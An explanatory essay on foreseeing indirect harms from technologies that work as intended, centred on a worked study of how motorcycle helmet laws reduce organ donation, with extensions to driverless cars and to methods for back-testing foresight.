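# How to anticipate indirect harms from AI that works as intended

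## What indirect harms are and why they are hard to foresee

An indirect harm of a technology is damage that results from the technology working as intended. For example, a navigation app that finds each driver the quickest route can send through traffic down a residential side street. Sociologists have written about the side effects of deliberate action since the 1930s, and later researchers measured them for particular safety measures. Motorcycle helmet laws, for instance, save riders and so reduce the supply of donated organs. AI makes such effects more serious mainly because so many people use it. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare. A side effect too small for any one user to notice can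 add up across that many people.

The direct effect of a system or measure is the change in the outcome its makers set out to improve, such as crashes for a driverless car or correct answers for a chatbot. An indirect harm falls outside that stated goal and happens because the system succeeds, not because it fails or someone misuses it. For instance, better answers from chatbots can draw people away from the online forums whose posts the chatbots were trained on.

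### Failure, misuse and wrong goals

Most schemes for sorting AI risks start from something going wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objected to this early on. Analysts at the time divided the risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories cover only the last step leading to the harm. The paper gives Europe's railways in 1914 as a counterexample. According to one prominent account, they helped cause and widen the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, even though the trains ran as their designers intended. The paper concedes that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but whatever the answer, a technology can in principle contribute to harm this way while working as intended.

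Later classifications include such cases under various names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), lists four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes (the system causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. The paper does not address structural risks further, because each tends to need its own remedy and a developer alone can do little about them. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and include effects on jobs and human autonomy in the last group.

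"Structural" and "systemic" do not mean quite the same thing as "indirect". Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give a structural reading of Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the emergency braking. Incentives go a long way to explain the death, but the system still failed. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) reproduces an academic conference's author checklist, which separates harms from misuse, harms from incorrect results, and harms that arise when the technology is "being used as intended and functioning correctly". The last category is closer to "indirect", but it is too broad, since it includes a surveillance system that hurts exactly the people its buyer wanted to hurt.

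Data on past harms do not always separate whether people used a system as intended from whether it worked. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, the coding rules distinguish intended use from misuse based on the use that led to the harm, "not on whether the system worked". A wrong diagnosis and a correct one with a bad side effect can therefore fall into the same category. Anyone who wants to count indirect harms from such data has to check whether the system worked in each incident.

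Indirect harms are hardest to distinguish from harms caused by wrong goals. Developers express what they want through instructions, examples and scores, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how these can omit consequences that become important once the system acts. The system then performs its task well but produces something its developers wanted to avoid. Suppose a video service trains a recommender to maximise viewing time, and viewers lose sleep. If the company wanted satisfied viewers and used viewing time as a proxy, it gave the recommender the wrong goal. If the company simply wanted viewing time, the lost sleep is an indirect harm. Because the distinction depends on what developers said they wanted, they have good reason to write it down before release. A rough test for the remaining cases is to imagine a version of the system that does more fully what its developers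 wanted. Harm from errors and wrong goals should shrink, while an indirect harm stays the same or grows.

### Five channels

Success turns into harm by several routes, or channels, and it is convenient to distinguish five, though they overlap.

- A lost by-product is something useful that the problem, or the old way of handling it, supplied on the side. A baker buys a well-insulated oven, and the tenant upstairs, whose rooms the old oven warmed, starts paying for heating.
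- Changed behaviour is a response to the improvement itself, as when a more economical car makes each mile cheaper and its owner drives more miles.
- Substitution moves people from whatever the measure removed or displaced to something with costs of its own. Parents take the television out of the bedroom, and the children watch their phones under the covers.
- Overload of a connected system happens further down the line: a bypass clears the town centre and delivers the same cars, sooner and all together, to a roundabout that cannot take them.
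- Loss of skill is slower. Someone who has followed satellite navigation for ten years discovers, when her phone dies, that she cannot find her way across her own city.

An indirect harm can be real and still cancel only part of a technology's benefit. Extra driving offsets up to a third of the fuel savings from efficient cars, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies manage new technologies. Some indirect harms are also harder to detect than others. The loss of a by-product tends to show up in somebody else's records, while the loss of a skill may go unnoticed until the tool is gone.

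### How researchers tell cause from coincidence

A causal estimate is a figure for how much of a change a measure caused. Ideally, researchers would compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is the same place over the same months without the measure. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers look for a substitute.

In an invented case, a health service gives the clinics in one region an AI system that answers patients' routine questions well, so patients phone the nurses less often. But the nurses had used those calls to ask about other symptoms, which occasionally led to a blood test and an early diagnosis of diabetes. A neighbouring region does not use the system.

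| Cases per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnoses, region with the system | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Diabetes diagnoses, region without it | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Broken wrists, region with the system | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Broken wrists, region without it | 40 | 42 | +2 |

Anyone who looked only at the region with the system would count ten lost diagnoses a month. Yet diagnoses rose by five next door, perhaps because the population was ageing, and without the system both regions would presumably have seen that rise. Difference-in-differences takes the change in places with the measure and subtracts the change in places without it:

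(90 − 100) − (85 − 80) = −15

The estimate is fifteen lost diagnoses a month, five more than the simple before-and-after figure. It assumes that, without the system, diagnoses in both regions would have changed by the same number. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the region with the system would have reached 106.25 diagnoses a month, and the loss would be 16.25. Researchers usually check whether the two regions followed similar trends in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

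Suppose a large employer left the region in the month the system arrived, and its staff moved away too. Diagnoses would fall, and people would wrongly blame the AI system. A negative control guards against this mistake. It is an outcome that the system should not affect, such as broken wrists, since answering routine questions doesn't change how many people break them. In the table, broken wrists rose by two in both regions, so the same subtraction gives zero, as expected. A result of minus eight would have suggested that the region had lost residents. The check catches only rival causes that affect both outcomes. It would miss a shortage of blood-test kits, for example, which would reduce diabetes diagnoses but not broken wrists.

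Difference-in-differences also needs a comparison region that the change hasn't reached. States often adopt a law at different times, so those without it can serve as the comparison. But a company can release a chatbot in most of the world on one day, which may leave no unaffected region to compare.

### Why foresight fails

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". The five causes he named include ignorance and error. Merton thought it was often sensible to act on partial knowledge, because finding things out takes time and effort that people need for other purposes. Error typically means assuming that what worked before will work again in changed circumstances. Another cause is the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the near result so badly that they do not look past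 it. People may also ignore consequences because of their basic values, when they act out of duty and consider the results irrelevant. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, which demanded hard work and thrift and so produced wealth that later eroded the ascetic way of life.

The last item is the self-defeating prediction. People act on a public forecast, and their actions can stop it from coming true. In Merton's example, Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers helped to spread the labour organisations that slowed the trend. This makes forecasters harder to grade, because if a predicted harm never arrives, the forecast may have been wrong or the warning may have prevented it.

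Better data would help with ignorance and error. It would do much less for people who could have known and did not look.

Psychological research offers further reasons why indirect harms are hard to foresee. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space, socially or in likelihood. The broad side effects of a new technology are distant in all four ways, so people picture them too sketchily to see how one effect sets off another. The paper also reviews laboratory studies in which people managing small simulated systems persistently misjudged feedback and accumulation.

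Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I.* describes something similar at a retreat in Hawaii in August 2024. The guests, from technology, academia, philanthropy and the arts, first successfully traced the later effects of inventions such as home air conditioning, the washing machine and GPS. When they turned to AI, they kept returning to its immediate effects. They did name some later ones, including a "Last Masters" problem, in which software takes over the junior tasks on which experts used to train and nobody is ready to succeed them. One gathering of invited guests is weak evidence, and the older inventions were easier partly because everyone already knew what their effects had been.

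David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, attributed the difficulty to timing. He argued in 1980 that while people can still steer a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms and users have adapted to the technology and will defend it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar present-day problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon also carries a risk, because policymakers may entrench measures that do not work.

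The record since 1980 suggests that foresight is more useful than Collingridge's dilemma, read literally, would imply. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to air pollution and other environmental problems, where regulators lagged behind but did catch up, largely because new machines tend to cause harm through mechanisms that are already known: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." On this argument, a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

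This is only partly reassuring about AI. The same article classes risks as hard to manage when they depend on how people respond. It does the same for technologies whose single name covers a loose bundle of capabilities, and AI is one of its examples. Indirect harms arise largely from people's responses, and there is no equivalent of the periodic table for predicting those. Still, the five channels predate new AI systems. Genus and Stirling take from Collingridge the idea that avoiding big mistakes may require knowledge of a class of similar decisions, which can exist before anyone understands the technology itself. If that is right, past safety measures with well-measured side effects are worth studying closely. Collingridge's own remedies relied more on the ability to change course than on prediction. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose performance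 tolerates error.

### Unintended is not the same as unforeseen

Merton chose the word "unanticipated" deliberately, but later writers, and eventually Merton himself, used it interchangeably with "unintended" and lost a useful distinction. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, illustrates the difference with a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not intend the drowsiness but fully expects it, and so tells the patient not to drive.

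Often somebody can foresee a side effect, but the people making the decision never ask them. In the invented clinics, the nurses knew what they learned from their telephone calls, while the managers who bought the software just counted the calls. Talking to the nurses for an afternoon would have helped the managers more than a forecasting model. Even when decision-makers do know about a problem, they may not act, because the cost falls on another department's budget or because no one can yet prove the harm. Andrews observes that lawsuits over harm typically require evidence that the harm has occurred, and that legislators usually take up an issue only after it has attracted headlines and organised advocates.

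Anticipating indirect harms starts with consulting people, and calculation comes later. An analyst lists possible harms, predicts how people will respond to the system, and estimates how large each harm could become. Small trials can then resolve some of the remaining uncertainty. Someone has to decide which possible harms justify changing the system or adding a safeguard elsewhere. After release, someone has to monitor for both the listed harms and harms nobody predicted.

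## Helmet laws and organ donors: one indirect harm measured in full

Motorcycle helmet laws are a useful first case because economists have estimated both the lives they save and the organ donations they prevent, in the same country over the same years. Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Moore (2011) estimated in *Donorcycles* that organ donations from people killed in road crashes rise by about 10% when American states repeal their helmet laws. Their 2010 working paper of the same title gives the full calculation.

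### How a helmet affects the supply of organs

Helmet laws are linked to organ donation by brain death, in which the whole brain permanently stops working while a ventilator supplies oxygen and the heart keeps beating. Organs deteriorate quickly once the heart stops, so in the years of the study almost all deceased donors were brain dead. Fewer than 1% of American deaths happen this way. Trauma doctors thought that riders without helmets were unusually likely to die this way, because a fairly slow crash can destroy the brain and leave the rest of the body intact. A crash that kills a rider in a helmet, or someone inside a car, is usually violent enough to ruin the organs too.

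The economists could study this because state helmet laws kept changing. Starting in 1966, the federal government twice used highway money to push states to require helmets, and it ended the second effort in 1995. Six states then repealed laws that covered all riders: Arkansas and Texas in 1997, Kentucky in 1998, Louisiana in 1999, Florida in 2000 and Pennsylvania in 2003. Louisiana brought its law back in 2004. Repeal usually left a rule for young riders only, which the economists count as no law because the police can hardly enforce it. About 98% of riders wore helmets in states with a universal law, compared with 54% in other states.

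A comparison between states would be hard to trust if states had repealed their helmet laws to get more organs. *Allocating Scarce Organs* (Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Teltser, 2019), a follow-up study, found no evidence that trends in organ donation entered the debates over repeal. Motorcyclists had lobbied for the freedom to choose whether to wear a helmet.

### Six repeals and one new law

The study uses yearly counts of deceased donors in 38 states from 1994 to 2007, divided by how the donor died. The method is difference-in-differences, as in the example of the clinics, but with many states and years at once:

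Donors(s,t) = α(s) + δ(t) + γ × law(s,t) + β × X(s,t) + ε(s,t)

Here s is the state, t is the year, and Donors is the number of organ donors who died in motor vehicle crashes, per million residents. α accounts for each state's usual level, and δ accounts for nationwide changes in a given year. "Law" equals 1 if the state required every rider to wear a helmet for at least six months of that year, and 0 otherwise. X stands for other factors that changed within states, such as speed limits, seat-belt laws, the weather, the age of the population and the rules for registering as a donor. ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The economists wanted to estimate γ, the change in donors associated with a helmet law.

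The estimate of γ was −0.491 donors per million residents without the controls in X and −0.543 with them. Donors who died on the road averaged 5.148 per million residents, so either estimate amounts to roughly a tenth of that group, or about 2.4% of all deceased donors.

The main concern is that something else, such as better hospital procedures or a publicity campaign, may have changed donation in the repealing states. To check for this, the economists looked at groups that a helmet law should hardly affect.

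| Donors per million residents | Change with a helmet law | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Died in motor vehicle crashes, everyone | −0.543 | 0.137 |
| Died in motor vehicle crashes, men | −0.558 | 0.109 |
| Died in motor vehicle crashes, women | +0.015 | 0.061 |
| Died in motor vehicle crashes, men aged 18–34 | −0.526 | 0.122 |
| Died in other accidents, men aged 18–34 | −0.018 | 0.031 |
| Died in any other way, everyone | +0.046 | 1.005 |

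The standard error measures how far chance alone might push an estimate, and an estimate within about two standard errors of zero could easily be due to chance. The last row is the obvious negative control, and it shows no effect. But it is a weak test because its standard error is nearly twice the size of the helmet effect, so another trend as large as that effect could go unnoticed.

The comparison between men and women is more convincing. Men make up about 90% of motorcyclists who die, and nearly all of the fall in donors was among men. A publicity campaign or a better hospital procedure would presumably have affected women as well. Among men aged 18 to 34, the law reduced the number of crash donors by 31%, while the number of donors of the same age and sex who died in other accidents hardly changed. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −0.508, far outside what chance would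 produce. For the whole population, the same calculation gives −0.309, which could be chance. The evidence is therefore strong for young men, the group in which the effect would be expected, but weaker for the population as a whole.

Helmet laws also discourage people from riding. Over the four years after a repeal, motorcycle registrations rose by 42% in the repealing states, from 11.7 to 16.6 per thousand residents, and by 15% elsewhere. A separate regression found that a helmet law lowers registrations by about 14%. The laws therefore save some lives, and lose some donors, because people give up motorcycles or never buy one. Most of the effect does not come from this drop in ownership. When the economists held registrations constant, the fall in deaths shrank only from 4.369 to 3.887 per million.

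The effect grew because riders took years to respond. Dickert-Conlin and colleagues estimate that donors rose by 0.63 per million three and a half years after a repeal and by 0.98 after seven. A study that stopped after the first year would have found a much smaller effect. New laws seem to work faster than repeals. When California introduced a helmet law in 1992, motorcyclist deaths fell by 38% within a year, before registrations had changed much. Six of the seven changes in the donor data were repeals, so the figures may understate the effect of adopting a law.

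A 2019 student thesis offers some contrary evidence. It extended the data to 2018 and found a fall in crash donors of about 12%, but the result did not hold across models and periods. It also found that helmet laws went with more crash donors aged 11 to 17, which makes little sense as an effect of helmets, so the student concluded that the method was flawed. That is a reasonable use of a negative control, but anyone who tests many age groups will sometimes get an odd result. Dickert-Conlin and colleagues got one too, among women aged 35 to 49 who died in other accidents. Their 2019 follow-up covered more law changes, used a second statistical method, and found an effect nearer 18%. Two of the three economists worked on both published studies, so the studies are not fully independent. The thesis casts more doubt on the exact figure of 10% than on the existence of the effect.

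### Lives lost for each life saved

The same regression, with motorcyclist deaths in place of donors, shows that a helmet law prevents 4.369 deaths a year per million residents, or 39% of the average. (Riders who feel safer may take more risks, but the estimate already includes any such response.) Dividing one result by the other gives the donors lost for each death prevented:

0.543 ÷ 4.369 = 0.124

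Each deceased donor supplied 2.7 transplanted organs on average:

0.124 × 2.7 = 0.33

If every one of those organs would have saved a life, a helmet law costs one patient's life for every three riders it saves.

Dickert-Conlin and colleagues call 0.33 an upper bound because it assumes that every transplant saves a life. A patient who misses one organ may get another later, and a patient with failing kidneys can live on dialysis in the meantime. Some recipients also die soon after the operation. One-year survival was 94% for kidneys, 87% for livers and 88% for hearts.

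The bound applies only to that assumption, and the other two numbers in the calculation could each be too low. The figure of 0.124 has a standard error of 0.039, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.05 and 0.20. The figure of 2.7 is the average for all deceased donors, but people who die in crashes tend to have healthier organs. According to Dickert-Conlin and colleagues, each crash donor supplied 3.85 transplanted organs in 2013, which would raise the estimate from 0.33 to 0.48 lives lost per life saved. Even the worst combination, 0.20 donors and 3.85 organs, gives 0.77, so helmet laws would still save lives on balance.

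The national totals are modest too. About 155 million Americans lived under universal helmet laws in 2007. Repealing all those laws would have killed roughly 677 more riders a year and produced 84 more donors, who would have supplied 227 organs. That year 7,287 patients died while waiting for a transplant.

### How patients and living donors responded

The sum assumes that everyone else in the transplant system behaves as before. The 2019 follow-up tested this assumption with national records of patients, donors and transplants. At the time, the United States had 58 donation areas, each with its own waiting lists, and an organ usually went first to patients registered in the area where the donor died. Patients could register in several areas if the hospitals agreed and they could reach those hospitals in time.

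After a helmet law repeal, transplants from crash donors rose by 3.2 a year per million residents, and 17.4 more patients per million joined the local waiting lists, or about five new patients for each extra organ. This ratio is imprecise because the waiting-list increase has a standard error of 8, but another method gave a similar result. Few of these patients can have been newly ill. About 43% of them lived outside the area, twice the usual share, and most had registered in more than one place. Patients who register in several places tend to be better educated and are more often in work. The best-known example is Steve Jobs, who lived in California but received a liver in 2009 in Memphis, where the typical wait was about a third of the national figure.

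The extra organs also displaced living donors. Dickert-Conlin and colleagues estimate that a repeal led to about 1.9 fewer living donors per million residents by their preferred method, and 3.6 fewer by a simpler one. Living donation fell most among patients' friends and acquaintances. Crash victims supplied 1.5 more kidneys per million residents, but living donors supplied at least 1.6 fewer, so the two changes cancelled out. Waiting times did not measurably shorten. But patients who received other organs did better. The share of transplanted livers still working after a year rose by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 83.4%, perhaps because a larger supply allowed closer matches.

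If these effects also work in reverse, then when a helmet law prevents a kidney donation from a crash victim, a friend or relative of the patient donates one instead. The loss of life is then smaller than the simple sum. Kidneys made up 1.81 of the 3.85 organs from each crash donor, and leaving them out lowers the figure of 0.48 to 0.25. But part of the harm then moves to the living donors, who undergo surgery they would otherwise have avoided, and almost no living person can donate a heart. The reversal is an inference, because these estimates come mostly from repeals of helmet laws.

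### Who foresaw the effect

Doctors had noticed the connection long before economists measured it, and were already calling motorcycles "donorcycles" on a website for trauma specialists. Two bills in 2003, California's Assembly Bill 1200 and New Mexico's Senate Bill 239, would have presumed that any rider who died without a helmet had agreed to donate organs. Both failed. Seven years later, Dickert-Conlin and colleagues knew of no earlier research on whether helmet laws reduce donation.

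The doctors were right that helmet laws reduce organ donation, but they overestimated the effect. One contributor to the trauma website recalled a study in which donations fell by a third after strict enforcement of helmet laws. A fall of a third is close to the effect on crash donors among young men, but more than ten times the effect on deceased donors as a whole. In 2008 a transplant surgeon told *The New York Times* that motorcycle deaths were "our No. 1 source of organs" and that a helmet law "could put us out of business". At the time, all road crashes together supplied about a fifth of deceased donors, and motorcycle crashes accounted for only part of that.

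A careful outsider using the average donation rate would instead have underestimated the loss of donors. In 2007, about 4% of people who died in motor vehicle crashes became donors. Multiplying that rate by the 4.369 deaths prevented per million gives a loss of 0.17 donors per million, a third of the measured 0.543. The average rate is too low for the riders helmet laws save, because 12.4% of riders who died without helmets became donors, compared with 3.5% of everyone else who died on the road. The doctors knew these riders were different and could have told the outsider, but no one had yet worked out how different they were.

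### Driverless cars and the same organs

Driverless cars could reduce the supply of donors in the same way, and people have said so for over a decade. Griffith (2014), in *If driverless cars save lives, where will we get organs?*, reported that Bre Pettis, then head of the 3D-printing company MakerBot, expected organ supply to become the next problem once cars stopped crashing. Adams and Hobson (2016), in *Self-Driving Cars Will Make Organ Shortages Even Worse*, urged the country to prepare at once. ATTN's *The Unintended Downside of Self-Driving Cars You Didn't See Coming* (2016) quotes their article's claim that one in five organ donations came from a vehicle accident. That was about right for deceased donors in 2007, but according to *Bet on Science* (2017), the share had dropped to 13.6% by 2016.

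The Unintended Consequences blog post *Autonomous Vehicles and Organ Donations* objects that such predictions cover only the first effect. It argues that crashes supply only a small share of the organs and that other changes could easily make up for the loss. For example, 54% of Americans had signed up as donors, while 95% supported donation. If all those supporters signed up, road deaths would have to fall by 43% before crash victims supplied fewer organs than they do now.

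This objection overlooks that only changes prompted by the scarcity of organs, as when a relative offers a kidney, reduce the harm that driverless cars cause. Other changes would happen with or without driverless cars. More donor sign-ups would hide the loss of organs but also increase it, because each person saved from a crash would have been more likely to donate.

The organ system does seem to respond to scarcity. In 2025, after a Senate investigation raised concerns about patient safety, the number of deceased kidney donors fell by 663, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). At the previous year's average of 1.32 transplanted kidneys per donor, that would have meant about 875 fewer transplants. The actual fall was 102, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* by UNOS, a non-profit that has long helped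 to run the transplant system. Hospitals discarded fewer kidneys, and living donors gave about a hundred more. This is one year with no comparison group, so other changes may have helped.

Over a longer period, doctors have found a new supply of organs by recovering them after the heart has stopped, which used to be rare and is now common. HealthDay's *Donation after circulatory death comprises about half of deceased donors* (2026) reports that such donors rose from 118 in 2000, or 2% of deceased donors, to 8,129 in 2025, or 49%. It is hard to say how much of that growth was a response to scarcity.

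People also won't respond in the same way to every change in supply. *Essays on the Economics of Organ Transplantation* (Lemont, 2019) includes a chapter on donors who died of opioid overdoses, written with the economists who did the helmet follow-up. Each overdose death produced 0.019 donors, far fewer than a helmetless rider's death, and patients showed only a limited response to the extra organs. An analyst who applied the helmet study's figure of five new names per organ would have overestimated that response.

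A rough estimate for driverless cars, before any such response, needs four numbers:

donors lost per year = D × s × r × c

D is the number of deceased donors a year, which UNOS puts at 16,550 for 2025, and s is the share who died in road crashes. According to the latest official report, the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* by Israni, Zaun and colleagues, 55.1% of donors in 2024 died of natural causes and 16.2% died in accidents that didn't involve motor vehicles. Crashes, suicide, homicide and all other causes make up the remaining 28.7%, and the crash share is lower than in 2014. The 13.6% from 2016 is therefore probably somewhat high for today, but using it gives about 2,250 crash donors a year.

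Here r is the share of driving that driverless cars replace, and c is the reduction in deaths per mile. The best-known safety figure comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the company's own analysis, its cars are involved in about 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fatal crashes are much rarer than injury crashes and more often involve high speed, so the reduction in deaths could be larger or smaller than 82%. The table therefore also includes a more cautious 50%.

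| Share of driving replaced | Donors lost a year if deaths per mile fall by 50% | Donors lost a year if deaths per mile fall by 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 (0.7% of all deceased donors) | 180 (1.1%) |
| 50% | 560 (3.4%) | 920 (5.6%) |
| 90% | 1,010 (6.1%) | 1,660 (10.0%) |

These figures are probably too high. They use the old crash share and assume that motorcyclists benefit as much as people in cars. In the 2007 figures, riders without helmets made up about 15% of crash donors, and a driverless car can save them only from collisions with cars. Extra trips in driverless cars would also offset some of the fall in deaths.

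Multiplying two published estimates gives a loss of about 820 donors a year, half the figure in the table's bottom right corner. Griffith cites a 2013 estimate by the Eno Center for Transportation, a research group in Washington, that 21,700 fewer people would die each year if 90% of vehicles drove themselves. According to Unintended Consequences, around 3.8% of people killed on the road become donors. Both inputs are old, and the number of deceased donors has roughly doubled since 2013. A fair guess is that a country where driverless cars do nearly all the driving would lose between 5% and 10% of its donors.

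That would be a real loss, but a small one compared with the lives saved. Most people who die on the road are not helmetless riders, and at the 2007 rate each of their deaths yields about 0.035 donors. If each crash donor provides 3.85 organs, and we again make the generous assumption that every organ saves a life, at most one patient would die for lack of an organ for every seven people driverless cars save. The same calculation for helmet laws, using the same organ count, gives one patient for every two riders saved.

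The drop in donors would also be gradual. Donors who died of overdoses fell from 2,714 in 2023 to 2,065 in 2024, according to *The Evolving Kidney Donor Pool Shaping Outcomes in Graft Survival*, and the total number of donors still rose. To reduce donors by the same 649 in a year, driverless cars would have to take over more than a third of all American driving, even with the 82% reduction. Waymo took several years to pass 100 million driverless miles, and Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. Any effect on organ donation to date is far too small to find in the records, so the predictions of 2014 and 2016 remain untested.

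## How to test whether a foresight method works

Trauma doctors foresaw that helmet laws would reduce organ donation, so people can anticipate at least some indirect harms. But this doesn't show that asking doctors is a reliable method, because the same doctors may have made a dozen wrong predictions that nobody remembers. A back-test looks for failures as well as successes by applying a method to past cases, using only what people knew before the outcome.

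### How to run a back-test

Some back-tests score forecasts that people made at the time. A new method has no old forecasts, so researchers have to run it on past cases with the outcomes hidden. Either way, they should take their cases from a list that someone could have drawn up in advance, such as every road-safety law that American states passed in the 1990s.

Famous surprises alone make a poor test of a foresight method. A paper by Thompson and Wetzel in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), a volume of conference proceedings, describes the 1850s surveys for a railway route to the Pacific. The survey reports never mentioned that the railway might nearly wipe out the bison. A collection of such cases would make everyone in the past seem unable to foresee harm. It would also make a method tested today look too good, because the method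 would never face a measure without serious side effects, where it might raise a false alarm.

Published research is skewed the same way, because a researcher who discovers that a safety measure backfires has an interesting paper, while one who looks for a side effect and finds none may never write it up. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a similar bias in news reports, which cover what happened and rarely mention uninteresting events that did not happen.

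Researchers then set a cut-off date and exclude everything written after it. A back-test of Florida's helmet law repeal in 2000 could use the results of California's 1992 law, but not economists' later work on organ donors. Even a briefing made only of old documents can reveal the outcome. If it includes a page on transplant waiting lists, readers can guess that the outcome involves organ donation, so someone who doesn't know the outcome should compile the briefing.

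Each prediction needs a channel, a direction, a size and a date, because a vague one such as "Helmet laws may affect the health service" can hardly turn out wrong. A testable version is "Helmet laws will reduce organ donors from road crashes by 5% to 20% within five years, because fewer riders will suffer brain death." Scorers should mark the channel, direction and size separately, since forecasters often get only some of them right. The doctors had the right channel and direction, but some expected far too large an effect.

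The scorers, who should not know which method produced which prediction, then count hits, misses and false alarms. They exclude predicted harms that did not occur because someone acted on a warning. *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance* (Morrison-Saunders, 1996) describes a mineral-processing plant in Western Australia that smelled of hydrogen sulphide and whose owners wanted to double its capacity. Because the smell was a known concern, the owners installed better pollution controls throughout the plant, and complaints became rare. Counting that warning as a false alarm would penalize the forecaster for a useful prediction. But scorers should require a record of a safeguard that could plausibly have worked, because otherwise forecasters could excuse any false alarm this way.

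### What the scores mean

Suppose researchers run a method on ten past safety measures, and it lists forty possible harms. Later studies have established that the measures caused five indirect harms, four of which are on the list.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real harms that the method found | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
| Share of listed harms that were real | 4 ÷ 40 | 10% |
| Misses | 5 − 4 | 1 |
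| False alarms for each hit | 36 ÷ 4 | 9 |

The 80% matters most to someone who is worried about missing a disaster, and the 10% matters most to whoever has to investigate the list. Neither figure is enough to judge a method by itself. For example, a method that listed every conceivable harm would find 100% of the real ones.

Suppose a rival method lists only five harms, two of them real, so it scores 40% on both measures. The longer list includes two more real harms but requires 35 more investigations, or 17.5 for each extra harm. If people can prevent the harms they find, the longer list is better when overlooking a harm is worse than having to do 17.5 investigations. That is probably true if an investigation takes an afternoon of phone calls, but it may not be if each one is a two-year trial.

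Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor score here. A forecaster who predicted that none of the forty harms would happen would be right on 36 of them, or 90%, but would miss all four that did happen.

Forecasters can do better by giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and researchers often grade these probabilities with the Brier score. They square the difference between each harm's probability and its outcome (1 if the harm happened, 0 if it did not), then average the results across all the harms. A lower score is better. Suppose four of forty possible harms happen. Giving every harm a 10% chance scores 0.09, only slightly better than the 0.10 for saying that nothing will happen. Another forecaster might give 40% to eight harms, three of which happen, and 2% to the other 32, one of which happens. This forecast scores about 0.07, and people can use it to decide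 which harms to examine first.

Yet the forecaster who said 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, meaning that harms given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Paleka and colleagues make the same point with a papal election, where giving each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show who is more likely to become pope. They recommend reporting several scores together.

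The 36 apparent false alarms may not all be false. Perhaps people took precautions against six of them, researchers looked for twelve and found nothing, and nobody checked the other eighteen. Excluding the six, between 12% (4 of 34) and 65% (22 of 34) of the listed harms could have been real, depending on how many of the unchecked eighteen were. Among the sixteen that somebody checked, 25% were real. A report of the test should give all three figures.

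### Audits of environmental predictions

The largest sets of checked predictions come from environmental impact assessment, in which developers or public agencies forecast the effects of a proposed project, such as a dam or a road. The United States began requiring these forecasts in 1970, and many other countries followed. Auditors have since compared some of the forecasts with what happened.

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They could audit only 488, because the other 377 lacked data, were too vague, or depended on timing. They judged 383 of the audited predictions, or 79%, to be accurate or nearly so. The true share for all 865 could be anywhere from 44%, if every unaudited prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. They found only six impacts that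 nobody had predicted.

Paul Culhane's audit of 29 American impact statements, in the same Environment Canada volume as the railway paper, shows how vagueness can make a forecaster look more accurate. The statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave a figure for the impact, and only one gave a numerical probability. Culhane's team checked 239 forecast impacts and rated 65 as close to the forecast. Another 64 fell within the range of a forecast too vague to be wrong. For example, a statement on a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, said that local schools had enough capacity for the new pupils, which fits anything from a fall in enrolment to a doubling. The remark was sensible, as Culhane points out, and a planner might have found it useful, but it can't count as evidence that the method works.

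The team found only fifteen outright contradictions. In one, according to a statement on a Virginia housing estate, there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a nearby firing range, but in 1983 a few dozen hit the estate. In another, the Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening a channel near Boston by predicting that larger tankers would use it, but fewer large ships came afterwards because their main customer, a power station, closed. Economic forecasts like this one were the least accurate. Only 9 of 65 were close, compared with 56 of the other 174. Forecasts of controversial impacts were also less accurate than average.

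In Australia, R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements in 1991 and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. It would be rash to conclude that British forecasters were better because their figure was 79%, since that figure includes predictions that were "nearly accurate". The result of any audit depends heavily on how close a prediction must be to count as accurate.

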